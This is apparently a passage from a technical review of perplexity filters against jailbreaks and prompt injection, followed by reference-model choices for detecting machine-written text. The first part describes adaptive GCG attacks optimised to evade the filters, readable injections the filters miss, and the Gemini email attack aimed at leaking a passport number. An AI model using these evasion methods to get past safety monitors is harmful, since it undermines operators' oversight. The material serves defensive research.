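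The rule is also weak. NVIDIA reports that it detects 31.19% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 7.44%. If 100 of every 100,000 prompts were jailbreaks, it would catch about 31 of them and wrongly block about 7,400 other prompts. Many of the false positives resembled system prompts, the standing instructions that developers write for a chatbot. This is unsurprising, since system prompts are also long and fluent.

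A better reference model would affect the two filters in opposite ways. If an operator kept both thresholds but replaced GPT-2 Large with a model that halves the perplexity of every text, the suffix filter would miss more attacks, because fewer suffixes would exceed its threshold of 1,845.65. The length filter would block more innocent prompts, because every ratio would double. The thresholds are therefore valid only for the model used to set them.

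Running a second model also takes time. In NVIDIA's test with prompts of 5 to 2,048 tokens, the recommended setup took 115 milliseconds per prompt on average with a GPU and about 2 seconds without one. According to the documentation, both filters are for English only and will produce many more false positives on other languages and on code.

### The target model as its own reference

Before a chatbot can answer, it has to process the prompt, which produces a probability distribution for the next token at every position. Normally only the distribution after the last token matters, because the answer starts there. A self-perplexity filter also looks up, at each earlier position, the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It averages the surprisals (the negative logs of these probabilities) and stops the model from answering if the average is too high.

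Scoring a prompt with the target model itself adds little computation. Serving software often skips the last step of the calculation at positions where it doesn't need a prediction, but the filter requires that step at every position, so there is sometimes extra work. The operator must also have access to the model's probabilities. A company that builds its product on another company's model may receive only the generated text, and then it can't use self-perplexity.

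Jain and colleagues introduced this filter in 2023 as one of several simple defences against GCG. They tested it with five models of about 7 billion parameters each (Vicuna, Falcon, Guanaco, ChatGLM and MPT), using a separate threshold for each model, taken from AdvBench. They optimised the 20-token attack suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco together. The whole-prompt filter caught all the attacks on four models and 99% on ChatGLM, while the windowed filter caught all of them on every model.

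On these attacks, the choice of reference made practically no difference. It did make a difference for innocent prompts, which the researchers took from AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions for testing chatbots:

| Reference and target | Innocent prompts passed, whole prompt | Innocent prompts passed, windowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna | 88.9% | 85.2% |
| Falcon | 97.3% | 96.2% |
| Guanaco | 94.3% | 83.9% |
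| ChatGLM | 95.7% | 97.5% |
| MPT | 92.4% | 92.9% |
| Average | 93.7% | 91.1% |

Vicuna and Falcon are the furthest apart on whole prompts, but the ranking of the models depends on the score. Guanaco ranks third on whole prompts and last on windows. ChatGLM flags fewer innocent prompts with windows than without.

These differences do not show that Vicuna is generally worse at scoring ordinary instructions, because each model's threshold was set by a single AdvBench request, the one with the highest perplexity under that model. If Falcon happened to give one harmful request an unusually high perplexity, nearly every prompt would pass its threshold. A threshold based on a percentile of innocent prompts would be more stable.

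*Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) set thresholds in that way. It used 5,000 ordinary English requests from real chatbot conversations and took the 90th percentile of perplexity for each target, so that each filter would reject one innocent prompt in ten. The thresholds were 536 for Qwen2.5-7B, 378 for Llama-3-8B, 304 for Llama-3-70B and 245 for Mistral-7B. An operator who switched from Mistral to Qwen and kept the threshold at 245 would reject more than a tenth of innocent requests, possibly a lot more. Tokenizers explain some of the spread, but the two Llama models use the same tokenizer and still differ by about 20%.

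An attacker who knows about the filter, as in the adaptive tests by Jain and colleagues, can change what GCG optimises. GCG normally searches for a suffix that minimises a loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}$, which is low when the model is likely to start complying with the request. The informed attacker minimises a mixture:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}.$$

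The second term is low when the suffix has low perplexity, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. As the researchers raised $\alpha$, the attack quickly became less effective than sending the harmful request with no suffix. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the best compromise was a 10-token suffix, which broke the model 52% of the time and passed the windowed filter 32% of the time. If the two were independent, about one suffix in six would do both.

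This result was encouraging, but it depended on the search methods available in 2023, which the researchers warned might improve quickly. The methods did improve, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues describe later attacks, such as AutoDAN and AdvPrompter, that aim for low perplexity and still break the target. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* treats low perplexity as a constraint that attacks have to satisfy in practice.

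The 2023 researchers were more worried about the false positives than about the adaptive attack. They called the filter heavy-handed and judged that no operator could accept dropping roughly one innocent request in ten. They suggested passing suspicious prompts to other defences instead of discarding them, or using the flags to identify users who repeatedly send attacks.

### The Gemini test

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes a test of a perplexity filter on a commercial model. The attacker hides instructions in an email, hoping that Gemini will read them while summarising the user's inbox and send the attacker the user's passport number. The filter scores only the retrieved email because that is the only part of the prompt the attacker can write. The attack's perplexity is therefore not averaged with that of the system prompt and the earlier conversation.

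Google DeepMind tested three attacks on early versions of Gemini 1.5. Beam Search produces strings of random-looking tokens, while TAP and Actor Critic write readable instructions. At a false positive rate of 1%, the filter caught 75% of the Beam Search attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 68.75% on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, but none of the readable attacks on either model. The attackers had not optimised their text to get past the filter, so the Beam Search results are probably optimistic.

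The gap between Flash and Pro is weak evidence of a real difference, because the percentages equal 12/16 and 11/16 and so may differ by a single attack string. The best window length in Google DeepMind's data was 20 tokens, which gave a detection rate of 81% with no false positives and 90.5% at a false positive rate of 1%. Choosing the window on the same data used to calculate the detection rate makes that rate somewhat higher than it would be on new attacks.

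The innocent texts in these tests were spam emails without hidden instructions. The report expects more false positives on code, URLs, mathematics and other text that naturally has high perplexity, and it doubts that one threshold and window length can suit every topic. An assistant for programmers would therefore need its own calibration, and the 1% figure is weak evidence of how it would perform.

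The report says that a proper implementation may need no extra computation, because it reuses the target's own probabilities. This is an advantage over a separate classifier for a service that handles millions of prompts.

### Odd as text or odd to the target

An outside model's score is evidence of how unusual a prompt is compared with the writing that model learned from, while self-perplexity is evidence of how unusual it is for the target model. The two scores often agree because both models learned from large amounts of human writing, but they differ in predictable cases.

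GPT-2 may give a very high score to a Finnish question or a snippet in a recent programming language, because it was trained mostly on English web pages written before 2019. That score comes mainly from divergence rather than entropy, so using a reference model trained on more text of this kind removes the problem. A current chatbot's training data probably includes plenty of both. But no model can predict the characters of a random identifier in a URL, so the entropy is high and the score stays high under any reference. This may be why Google DeepMind expected false positives on URLs even with a large and recent model.

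Self-perplexity can also take the conversation into account. The message "Continue" is meaningless by itself but ordinary after the chatbot has stopped halfway through a list. The target already has the list in its context, so it can give the message a sensible probability. An outside model could do the same if the operator sent it the whole conversation, but this would take more time, and the conversation might exceed the 1,024 tokens that GPT-2 can process at once.

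On the other hand, developers train chatbots mainly to write good answers. The last stages of training usually do not reward a model for predicting what users type, so its probabilities for user messages may drift unchecked. A plain language model without these stages arguably gives a better measure of whether a text is normal. None of the tests above compares the two kinds of model on the same prompts at the same false positive rate, so it is hard to tell how much this matters.

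Sometimes the attack is less odd than the innocent text around it, and then no threshold for flagging odd text works. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) used perplexity under Llama-2-7B to look for passages that an attacker had planted in three collections of documents. The AUC was 0.760 on HotpotQA and 0.548 on Natural Questions, which both contain general-knowledge text. On FiQA, which contains financial text, it was 0.197, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The planted passages there had an average perplexity of 11.4, compared with 20.1 for the genuine ones. An operator could reverse the rule and flag fluent passages, but this would remove the most readable genuine documents and would fail on HotpotQA, where the planted passages tend to have higher perplexity than the genuine ones.

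According to the survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), attack papers typically compute perplexity with the target model, while defence papers more often use one common model for all prompts. A defender who uses GPT-2 therefore can't tell from a low perplexity in an attack paper whether the attack would get through, and has to score the attack strings again with GPT-2.

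### The circularity of self-perplexity

Self-perplexity uses the target model's own probabilities to judge whether a prompt is acceptable. This reference is circular because the attacker is trying to manipulate that same model, so the attack can influence the measurement meant to detect it.

The order of the tokens limits this influence. A token's surprisal depends only on the tokens before it, so the model scores the first token of an attack using only the text that precedes the attack. It scores later tokens in a context that the attacker wrote. Suppose the tokens in a 20-token suffix would average 14 bits of surprisal if none of them made the others easier to predict, which is a perplexity of 16,384. If the first five tokens lower the surprisal of the other fifteen to 6 bits each, the average falls to 8 bits and the perplexity to 256. The first five tokens still have high surprisal, and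 a filter with short windows could catch them.

An outside model also reads the earlier attack tokens, so an attacker could prepare the context for it too, but the string would then have to work on two models, which may split text into tokens differently. When the target is also the reference, the string only has to work on one model, and each test of its effect on the target also gives its perplexity. An operator can also keep the outside model's identity secret, whereas anyone with the weights of an open target model already has its self-perplexity filter.

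In the Gemini report, the filter caught 68% of Beam Search strings that the attackers optimised on Gemini 1.5 Pro, but 90% of strings that they optimised on Gemma 2, a smaller Google model, and then used against Pro. If Pro did the scoring in both cases, it scored strings made for Pro as less odd than strings made for another model, which is what we would expect if the scoring is circular. However, the number of strings was probably small, and strings made for Gemma 2 may be odder in general.

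The circularity matters less than it might seem, because the filter uses the model's token probabilities, not its answer to a question. Google DeepMind also tested self-reflection, in which Gemini reads the email and answers whether it contains an attack. A sentence like "this email has passed a security check" might change that answer. The same sentence affects a perplexity filter only through how predictable its tokens are, so an attacker can still lower the score, but only by making the text more predictable.

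Retraining is the more practical problem. Vicuna and Guanaco are both fine-tuned from Meta's original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and use the same tokenizer, yet Vicuna passed 88.9% of the innocent prompts and Guanaco 94.3% of the same ones. The difference must come from the fine-tuning, including its effect on the AdvBench request that set the threshold. A developer who updates a chatbot every few months can expect such changes each time, even if the update is unrelated to security. For defences in general, the Gemini report recommends fresh tests on every version, because results on Gemini 1.5 often ran counter to those on Gemini 2.0.

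An update can also weaken the filter against particular attacks. If the new model was trained on published attack strings, it will give them a lower perplexity, whether or not it has learned to refuse the requests attached to them. An operator therefore needs to rescore known attacks and a sample of innocent prompts after each update.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues offer a partial solution. Their detector measures how uncertain the target is at each token of the system prompt, which the operator wrote and can trust. The median of these values and their typical distance from it form a baseline, and the detector scores each token of the user's message relative to that baseline. After an update, the operator can recompute the baseline in a single pass. In their test on Llama-2-7B, surprisal was a better signal than uncertainty when each was accumulated over the prompt in the same way, but they kept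 uncertainty because the system prompt gives it a natural baseline. They still advise operators to recalibrate periodically and to check false positives across languages and subjects.

A fixed outside model avoids all of this, but it gets out of date. GPT-2 was not trained on the names of products, people and events from after 2019, so innocent prompts about current topics will score as increasingly unusual over time. The operator can correct for this by raising the threshold from time to time, but will then miss more attacks.

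### Perplexity filters in 2026

Researchers still use perplexity filters as a standard test for new attacks, but they do not agree on the reference model. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) sets the threshold at the highest score among the original harmful requests, as the 2023 self-perplexity study did. But it computes the scores with GPT-2, because some of its targets are commercial models whose token probabilities are not available. It presents this as the original method, although the original filter used each target as its own reference. Results reported against "the perplexity filter of Jain et al." can therefore come from different filters.

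The choice of scoring model does not always change the conclusion. *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026) compared the naturalness of prompts from two attack methods and found the same gap whether the target or an outside Llama-3.1-8B scored them. A gap that appears under both models is better evidence than a gap under one, and the additional scoring takes little compute compared with running the attacks.

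Performance under self-perplexity varied across the six targets that Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested. They chose innocent prompts whose whole-prompt perplexity matched that of fluent attacks, so the AUC for whole prompts was close to 0.5 by design. With the best window length for each model, the AUC ranged from 0.77 on Llama-2-7B to 0.91 on Qwen2.5-7B. The best length was a single token for two models, 10 tokens for three and 15 for one. With 10-token windows for every model, the range would have been 0.77 to 0.85. The researchers matched the innocent prompts separately for each model, so some of the variation may come from the prompts.

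Perplexity detectors still miss readable jailbreaks. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, a perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 records, even though the attacks, which came from more than 40 public sources, were not written to evade it. Average attack success was 1.8 percentage points lower with the defence than without it, but the detector can't have caused the drop because it never flagged anything. Success rates alone might have made it look slightly effective.

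The most promising use, close to what the 2023 study suggested, is to use perplexity to select prompts for a slower check. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried this with Llama Guard, a separate model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe and takes about half a second per prompt. Their stream contained 17,297 prompts, of which 724 were attacks, and the harmless prompts were chosen for their high perplexity. A five-token windowed filter let the system skip 18% of the Llama Guard calls, while their own detector let it skip 42% at nearly the same overall accuracy. A false positive from the first filter adds half a second of computing time instead of causing a refusal, but a fluent attack that passes the filter never reaches Llama Guard.

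## Flagging machine-written text: a small general model or one that resembles the source

Prompt filters flag high surprisal, but most detectors of machine-written text flag low surprisal, because chatbots produce probable tokens more consistently than people do. A person might write that a harbour "smelled of diesel and oranges". Most language models would give "oranges" a low probability there, and a page of human prose usually contains several words like that.

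A prompt filter works better if its reference model predicts ordinary human writing well, since innocent prompts then get lower scores. The same ability can make a detector worse, because human and machine writing get similar scores if the reference predicts both well. Some researchers therefore recommend a small general model, which predicts human writing poorly. Others try to make the reference resemble the source model (the model that wrote the text), so that machine writing gets especially low surprisal.

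### The curvature score

A detector that measures only perplexity can't distinguish whether text is predictable because of its subject or because a machine wrote it. *Luminol-AIDetect* reports average perplexities for eight kinds of text under GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters. Human-written recipes and machine-written poems both averaged 7.3, so a threshold that labels the average human recipe as human also labels the average machine-written poem as human.

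The curvature score avoids much of this problem by comparing a text with slightly altered copies of itself. To make a copy, the detector deletes a few short stretches of the text and has a second model fill the gaps. The reference model $q$ then scores the original $x$ and the $k$ copies $\tilde{x}_1,\dots,\tilde{x}_k$:

$$d(x) = \log q(x) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log q(\tilde{x}_i).$$

Suppose a machine-written recipe and a human-written one both have a log-probability of −300. If copies of the machine-written recipe average −330 and copies of the human-written one average −304, their scores are 30 and 4. A recipe and its copies share a subject that is equally easy to predict, so the subject's effect on the score mostly cancels out.

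The score works because a language model usually picks tokens near the top of its own distribution, so most replacements are less probable than the original. People don't choose words that way, so a replacement for a word they wrote may well be more probable. Mitchell and colleagues introduced the score in 2023 with the detector DetectGPT. The name "curvature" refers to the idea that machine-written text sits near a local peak of the model's probability.

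Detection also depends on the quality of the copies. In *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023) compared three sizes of T5, the model that filled the gaps. The smallest produced clumsy replacements, which lowered the probability of every copy, so human and machine texts both had high curvature and were hard to tell apart. Replacing fewer tokens generally worked better, except at 1%, where some copies were probably identical to the original. Longer texts were easier to classify, with little further gain beyond 75 to 100 tokens.

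### Small models as general detectors

DetectGPT was designed to use the source model as the reference. A teacher with a suspicious essay usually doesn't know which model might have written it, and the developers of commercial models often don't release the probabilities. Mireshghallah and colleagues therefore tested how well one model can detect another's text. They used 23 reference models, with 70 million to 6.7 billion parameters, and 15 source models. Each test pool contained 300 human texts, either Wikipedia passages or short stories, and 300 machine texts that continued the first 20 tokens of the human ones.

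The best fully trained reference was one of the smallest, Meta's OPT-125M. On text from ChatGPT, it had an AUC of 0.81. OPT-6.7B, which has the same design but is about fifty times larger, had 0.58, and GPT-J-6B had 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. Across all sources, OPT-125M averaged 0.92 and OPT-6.7B averaged 0.46. OPT-6.7B did especially badly on text from small models, often giving the human text the higher curvature.

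Partly trained models did even better. Pythia's developers published copies of the models saved throughout training, and the researchers tested six, from step 1,000 to the final step, 143,000. The final copy was consistently the worst detector, and the best always came from the middle of training. Three intermediate copies of Pythia-160M came within 0.05 of the AUC that the source models achieved on their own text, while OPT-125M came within 0.07.

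Mireshghallah and colleagues attribute this to the size of the source relative to the reference. In their data, a reference tended to give higher curvature to machine text than to human text only when the source was at least as large as the reference. A small reference therefore works on nearly every source, while a large one works only on other large models. They suggest that partly trained models work well for a similar reason, because these models have not yet fitted their training data closely and so give high scores to a wider range of text.

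This explanation fits the failures on small sources but not the most striking example. ChatGPT's size was undisclosed, but it was very probably larger than GPT-J-6B, so on this account GPT-J-6B should have given its text high curvature, but the AUC was 0.45. The same paper also found that the larger reference gave human text higher probability and higher curvature than the small one did, which fits the result better. If a reference predicts human writing well, machine writing stands out less, whatever the size of the source.

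This account also fits the partly trained models. Michaelov and colleagues found that early in training, a model's probabilities track how often single words and short sequences occur. A reference model at that stage can recognise fluent, conventional wording but misses much of the context that makes a human writer's less usual choices predictable. That may help a detector, although nobody has tested this explanation directly.

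The 2023 results also give some support for choosing a reference that resembles the source. On text from OPT-6.7B, using the same model as the reference gave an AUC of 0.91, and using other OPT models gave 0.87 to 0.89. The smallest GPT-Neo, which was trained on similar data, reached 0.86, compared with 0.84 for a GPT-2 of the same size trained on different data. Resemblance helped, but much less than small size did across the whole experiment.

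### Fine-tuning the reference on the source's text

The first argument for using a reference that resembles the source is that source models change while a fixed reference does not. Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DALD*, kept GPT-Neo as the reference while testing successive versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Detection was erratic and mostly got worse with newer versions.

To fix this, they fine-tuned the reference model on text from the source. They took 5,000 prompts and responses, mostly from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and trained Llama-2-7B to predict the responses but not the prompts, which people wrote. The training changes only a small set of added weights. The detector then uses the fine-tuned model in place of the original. This method requires examples of the source's writing but not its probabilities.

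Fine-tuning Llama-2 raised the AUC from 0.707 to 0.995 on news articles written by GPT-4, and from 0.800 to 0.979 on answers to medical questions. About 2,000 examples were enough for the best results. Fine-tuning on 1,000 German examples gave an AUC of 0.996 on German text, compared with 0.881 for an existing detector. This suggests that fine-tuning could solve the language problem of the bigram filter, provided the operator has machine-written text in the right language.

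Zeng and colleagues also support the method with a theorem. Suppose human and machine texts differ by at least $\Delta$ in curvature when the source model scores them. If fine-tuning brings the reference's score for every text to within $\Delta/3$ of the source's, the two groups will still be at least $\Delta/3$ apart under the reference. This inference is sound, but the theorem assumes that a modest number of fine-tuning examples brings the scores that close, so the experiments are better evidence for the method.

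The fine-tuned reference also worked on text from models it had not been trained to imitate. After training only on GPT-4 text, it had AUCs of 0.988 to 0.999 on three kinds of text from Claude 3, compared with 0.994 to 0.999 after training on Claude's own text. The researchers conclude that commercial chatbots write in similar ways. If so, the reference may need to resemble chatbots in general more than any particular source.

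### Using a commercial model as the reference

*Glimpse* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses a strong commercial model as the reference instead of training an open one to imitate it. This is difficult because a commercial service returns only part of the probability distribution. For each position in the text, a customer could get the probability of the actual token and of a few top candidates, but not of the tens of thousands of other tokens.

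The missing probabilities matter because the detector uses a newer version of curvature, from Fast-DetectGPT, which replaces the altered copies with an expected score calculated from the full distribution. But this calculation needs only the probabilities, not the tokens they belong to. Glimpse keeps the top probabilities and estimates the rest, assuming that they decrease with rank and that the whole list adds up to 1.

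The simplest version assumes that each probability after the last known one is a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of the one before. In the paper's example, the text so far is "President", and the top three candidates are "Joe" at 0.37, "Biden" at 0.24 and "Donald" at 0.11. That leaves 0.28 for all other tokens. With a long list, $\lambda$ has to satisfy

$$0.11\,(\lambda + \lambda^2 + \lambda^3 + \dots) = 0.28,$$

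which gives $\lambda \approx 0.72$. The fourth candidate then gets about 0.079, the fifth about 0.057, and so on. Two other versions use a different declining curve and a small neural network.

With GPT-3.5 as the reference, the average AUC was about 0.95 over text from five commercial models: ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Bao and colleagues take this as evidence that the latest models can detect their own output, but GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, also detected text from Anthropic and Google models. The result is also hard to reconcile with a general rule that large reference models detect poorly.

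The method depends on the probabilities that the commercial service returns. Wong, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *kNNProxy* that the method's default setting used GPT-4's top probabilities, which OpenAI's current interface no longer provides. For part of their comparison, they had to use davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, instead. Even when the probabilities are available, a developer can update a model without notice, so thresholds need rechecking, as they do with self-perplexity.

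### Adding a store of examples to a fixed model

Wong and colleagues leave the reference's weights unchanged and add a searchable store of machine-written text. For each position in that text, the store holds a numerical representation of the preceding context, computed by the reference, and the token that came next. When the detector scores a new text, it looks up the $k$ stored contexts most similar to the current one. The tokens that followed them form a second prediction, which the detector blends with the reference's own:

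$$\hat{\pi}(v) = \lambda\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(v) + (1-\lambda)\sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j\,\mathbb{1}\{y_j = v\}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)$ is the probability that the fixed model gives to token $v$, and $y_j$ is the token that followed the $j$-th stored context. The indicator $\mathbb{1}\{y_j=v\}$ is 1 if $y_j$ is $v$ and 0 otherwise. The weights $\alpha_j$ sum to 1 and are larger for closer matches, and $\lambda$ sets how much the blend relies on the fixed model.

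Suppose the fixed model gives both "crucial" and "handy" a probability of 0.10. The stored contexts that were followed by "crucial" have a total weight of 0.6, and none were followed by "handy". With $\lambda = 0.5$, the probability of "crucial" rises to 0.35 and that of "handy" falls to 0.05. Their surprisals, both 3.3 bits before, become 1.5 and 4.3 bits. Text with wording typical of chatbots therefore gets a lower total surprisal, and other text gets a higher one.

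*kNNProxy* includes an example in which a human and GPT-4 answer a question about health care in Kenya. Under Falcon-7B alone, the human answer had an average log-probability of −2.66 per token and GPT-4's had −2.71, so the human answer looked slightly more machine-like. With the store added, the averages fell to −3.35 for the human answer and −2.99 for GPT-4's, so GPT-4's answer correctly looked more machine-like.

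Larger stores worked better, with the AUC rising from 0.879 with 10,000 entries to 0.943 with 6 million. However, part of the method's gain comes from a limit on how far any single token can lower the total, which is unrelated to resembling the source. The limit keeps one very improbable word from dominating the score, and it raised the AUC from 0.911 to 0.943 in the researchers' test of separate settings.

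The paper bounds the difference between the store's predictions and the source's. One term of the bound grows with the distance to the retrieved contexts, and the other shrinks as more contexts contribute, which makes the bound a sensible guide to choosing $k$. But it guarantees nothing at realistic sizes. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 1,024 retrieved contexts, the second term exceeds 2,000, while the measured difference can never exceed 2.

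The same idea can help identify which model wrote a text. The researchers built a separate store for each of four models and attributed a text to the model whose store gave it the highest probability. The attribution was correct 84% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The method only works if the model that wrote the text is one of the candidates.

### What the average figures compare

Wong and colleagues tested the methods on text from eight commercial models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Their summary gives an average AUC of 0.893 for a fixed reference, 0.923 for DALD, 0.930 for Glimpse with davinci-002 and 0.990 for their own method. These figures suggest that the store is far ahead, but the last one uses a different statistic from the other three. The first three use Fast-DetectGPT, and the fourth uses Binoculars, which compares two models. The full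 results separate the two:

| Reference | Average AUC, Fast-DetectGPT | Average AUC, Binoculars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed models | 0.893 | 0.974 |
| DALD | 0.923 | 0.866 |
| Glimpse with davinci-002 | 0.930 | not tested |
| kNNProxy | 0.954 | 0.990 |

When both use the same statistic, the store scores 0.024 higher than Glimpse. With the Binoculars statistic, the store raises the score of a fixed pair of models by only 0.016, from 0.974. The two detectors with fixed models, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, differ by 0.081, which is more than the gain from any of the three methods. That difference reflects a change of models as well as statistic, since Fast-DetectGPT used GPT-J and GPT-Neo while Binoculars used two versions of Falcon.

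Using davinci-002 instead of GPT-4 also affects how Glimpse compares with kNNProxy. On the five of eight sources for which the paper reports results with GPT-4, Glimpse averages between 0.956 and 0.958, depending on how it fills in the missing probabilities. kNNProxy averages 0.950 on the same sources with the same statistic, so Glimpse was slightly better when it could use the reference it was designed for. The practical advantage of kNNProxy's store is that OpenAI can't withdraw it.

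Under Binoculars, DALD used two versions of Llama-2, while the fixed detector and kNNProxy used Falcon. Because the base model changed along with the method, DALD's low figure doesn't show that fine-tuning harms the detector. A fair test would be to fine-tune the Falcon model on the same GPT-4 responses.

The store must also suit the text being examined. On DetectRL, a benchmark that includes paraphrased and otherwise disguised machine text, a store built from the benchmark's own training examples gave AUCs of up to 0.999. For stores from a different topic or source, the researchers reported the F1 score, which combines the share of machine texts caught with the share of flags that are correct. The best version averaged about 0.91, which is still good and closer to what a school could expect, since a school won't have a matching training set for each assignment.

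### Do the two views conflict?

The two lines of work appear to give opposite advice because they compare different alternatives. Mireshghallah and colleagues wanted one reference model for unknown sources and used every model unmodified. On average, their best small model was slightly worse than the source model at detecting the source's own text. Their 2023 experiment therefore shows that a small model beats a large model unlike the source, but not that it beats a model that imitates the source well.

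An experiment in *DALD* contains both patterns. The researchers scored text from Claude 3 with three open models, before and after fine-tuning each one on chatbot text. Averaged over medical answers, news and stories, the AUCs were:

| Reference | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 0.939 | 0.945 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.908 | 0.972 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.866 | 0.965 |

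Before fine-tuning, GPT-Neo, the smallest and oldest model, was the best detector and the largest and newest was the worst, as expected from the 2023 results. Fine-tuning helped the two larger models much more, and both overtook GPT-Neo. This is probably because a larger model can learn the patterns in a chatbot's writing more precisely from a few thousand examples. The best size for a reference model therefore depends on whether it has been fine-tuned.

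The gap between 0.972 and 0.965 is too small to rank the two Llama models. The paper reports AUCs of 0.942, 0.963 and 0.994 in different places for what appears to be the same setup, Llama-2 fine-tuned to detect Claude 3's medical answers. The reversal between the columns is more reliable because it depends mainly on GPT-Neo's gain being small compared with gains of 0.06 and 0.10.

The 2023 study also used a different statistic, measuring curvature with altered copies, while the later papers mostly used the calculated version. With the calculated version, even a large general model did fairly well. Davinci-002, to which Bao and colleagues attribute 175 billion parameters, averaged 0.930 over the eight sources without fine-tuning, ahead of the much smaller GPT-J and GPT-Neo at 0.893. The altered copies may therefore explain some of the weakness of large references in 2023.

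The 2023 study also used different sources from the later studies. Most were raw language models, such as GPT-2 and OPT, which continue a text in whatever style it began. The later studies used chatbots, whose tuning makes their writing more predictable and possibly more alike. That similarity would explain why a reference model trained on GPT-4 text could detect Claude's writing. It also weakens the objection that a reference model can imitate the source only if you know what the source is.

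An operator who can collect a few thousand recent chatbot responses therefore has good reason to adapt a medium-sized model to them. Without such examples, a smaller or older model is the safer choice. None of the three later papers tested a reference as small as OPT-125M, so there is no direct comparison. Their newest source models date from early 2025, so the AUCs may not hold for the chatbots people use now.

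### Experiments that change only the reference

Comparisons between detectors usually change several things at once. A few papers from 2026 change only the model that supplies the probabilities and keep the detector and texts the same, which makes it easier to judge how much the choice of model matters.

The shuffling detector in *Luminol-AIDetect* performed almost the same with GPT-2 as with GPT-Neo on English text from eight subject areas. The false positive rate stayed at 0.1%, and the share of machine texts missed changed by 0.6 percentage points. The rise of 0.061 in the false positive rate came entirely from a separate test on news in 18 languages, where the rate had been close to zero with GPT-Neo. This is consistent with GPT-2 having been trained mostly on English.

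The paper's conclusion that the ranking of the detectors stayed the same is true for missed machine texts, but the ranking reversed for false positives in the multilingual test. Luminol-AIDetect had the lowest false-positive rate of the three detectors with GPT-Neo but the highest with GPT-2, at 6.1% compared with 0.9% for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.2% for Binoculars. Someone choosing a detector mainly to avoid false accusations would reach a different conclusion depending on the reference model.

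Özdaş and Osmanoğlu (2026), in *DWT-Fusion*, compared four references: GPT-Neo-2.7B, GPT-J-6B, Falcon-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. Their detector treats the token log-probabilities as a signal, like a sound recording, and measures how strongly they fluctuate over short and longer stretches. They averaged the AUC over 15 versions of the detector for each reference and dataset. The best reference was different each time:

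| Dataset | Best reference | Average AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HC3, answers from people and ChatGPT | GPT-J-6B | 0.883 |
| M4, several sources, subjects and languages | LLaMA-3-8B | 0.773 |
| MAGE, many sources and subjects | GPT-Neo-2.7B | 0.674 |

The best reference model depends on both the texts and the statistic. The largest model worked best on M4 and the smallest on MAGE, so size alone doesn't predict the best choice. On M4, LLaMA-3 was best for the fluctuation scores, but Falcon was best for the plain average log-probability.

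Özdaş and Osmanoğlu also combined the references and the different versions of the score by voting. The best voting combination had a higher AUC than the best single version on all three datasets, with the largest gain on MAGE, from 0.714 to 0.747. Voting avoids picking one reference but requires running four models. The detector still wasn't usable on MAGE, where every method in the paper caught fewer than 3% of machine texts at a false positive rate of 1%.

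Wong and colleagues tested five base models with the same store and statistic. Falcon-7B had an average AUC of 0.836 over five sources, while Falcon-7B-Instruct, the same model after training to follow instructions, had 0.953. The two have the same size and design, so the difference must come from the additional training, which makes a model write more like a chatbot. GPT-Neo came second with 0.941, ahead of Llama-2 (0.924) and Llama-3.1 (0.913), even though it is the smallest and oldest of the five models.

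They also changed the model that wrote the text in the store. A store of GPT-4's writing detected two versions of Claude 3 with AUCs of 0.966 and 0.975, while a store of Claude's writing gave 0.916 and 0.937. This is the opposite of what we would expect if close resemblance to the source mattered most. The collections may have differed in size, subject or the age of the model, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 resembles Claude 3 more than an earlier Claude does. But it does show that using text from the same developer's models doesn't guarantee the best detection.

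### Human text that the reference has memorised

Low surprisal can also mean that the reference model memorised the text during training. Song lyrics, scripture and standard contract clauses appear on thousands of web pages, and a model that has memorised them can predict each word from the ones before it. An altered copy is then much less probable than the original, so curvature is also high, and a detector would flag the text as machine-written even if a person wrote it.

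Mireshghallah and colleagues explain that earlier work used the curvature test, which compares a text with altered copies, to find out whether the text was in a model's training data. A high score can therefore mean either that a model wrote the text or that the reference model was trained on it. Larger models are better at recognising their training data, which the researchers attribute to a greater capacity to memorise.

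This could also account for part of the 2023 result. Half of the experiment used Wikipedia passages as human text, and most of the reference models were trained on the Pile, a large public collection that includes Wikipedia. If the larger models had partly memorised those passages, they would have given the human texts higher curvature, which would have lowered their AUCs. Partly trained models were trained on less of the data and would have memorised less. The study did not test this. Repeating it with human texts written after the reference models were trained would show how much of the small models' advantage remains.

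The perplexities in *Luminol-AIDetect* are consistent with a milder version of the problem, in which the reference knows a type of text well without having memorised it word for word. GPT-Neo's training data included many scientific abstracts and Wikipedia, while OpenAI left Wikipedia out of GPT-2's. The table gives average perplexities for human and machine texts under each reference, and the ratio between them:

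| Text | GPT-Neo: human, machine | Ratio | GPT-2: human, machine | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific abstracts | 11.7, 4.8 | 2.4 | 26.3, 8.5 | 3.1 |
| Wikipedia | 11.6, 3.8 | 3.1 | 18.1, 5.0 | 3.6 |
| News | 13.0, 4.4 | 2.9 | 15.3, 5.1 | 3.0 |
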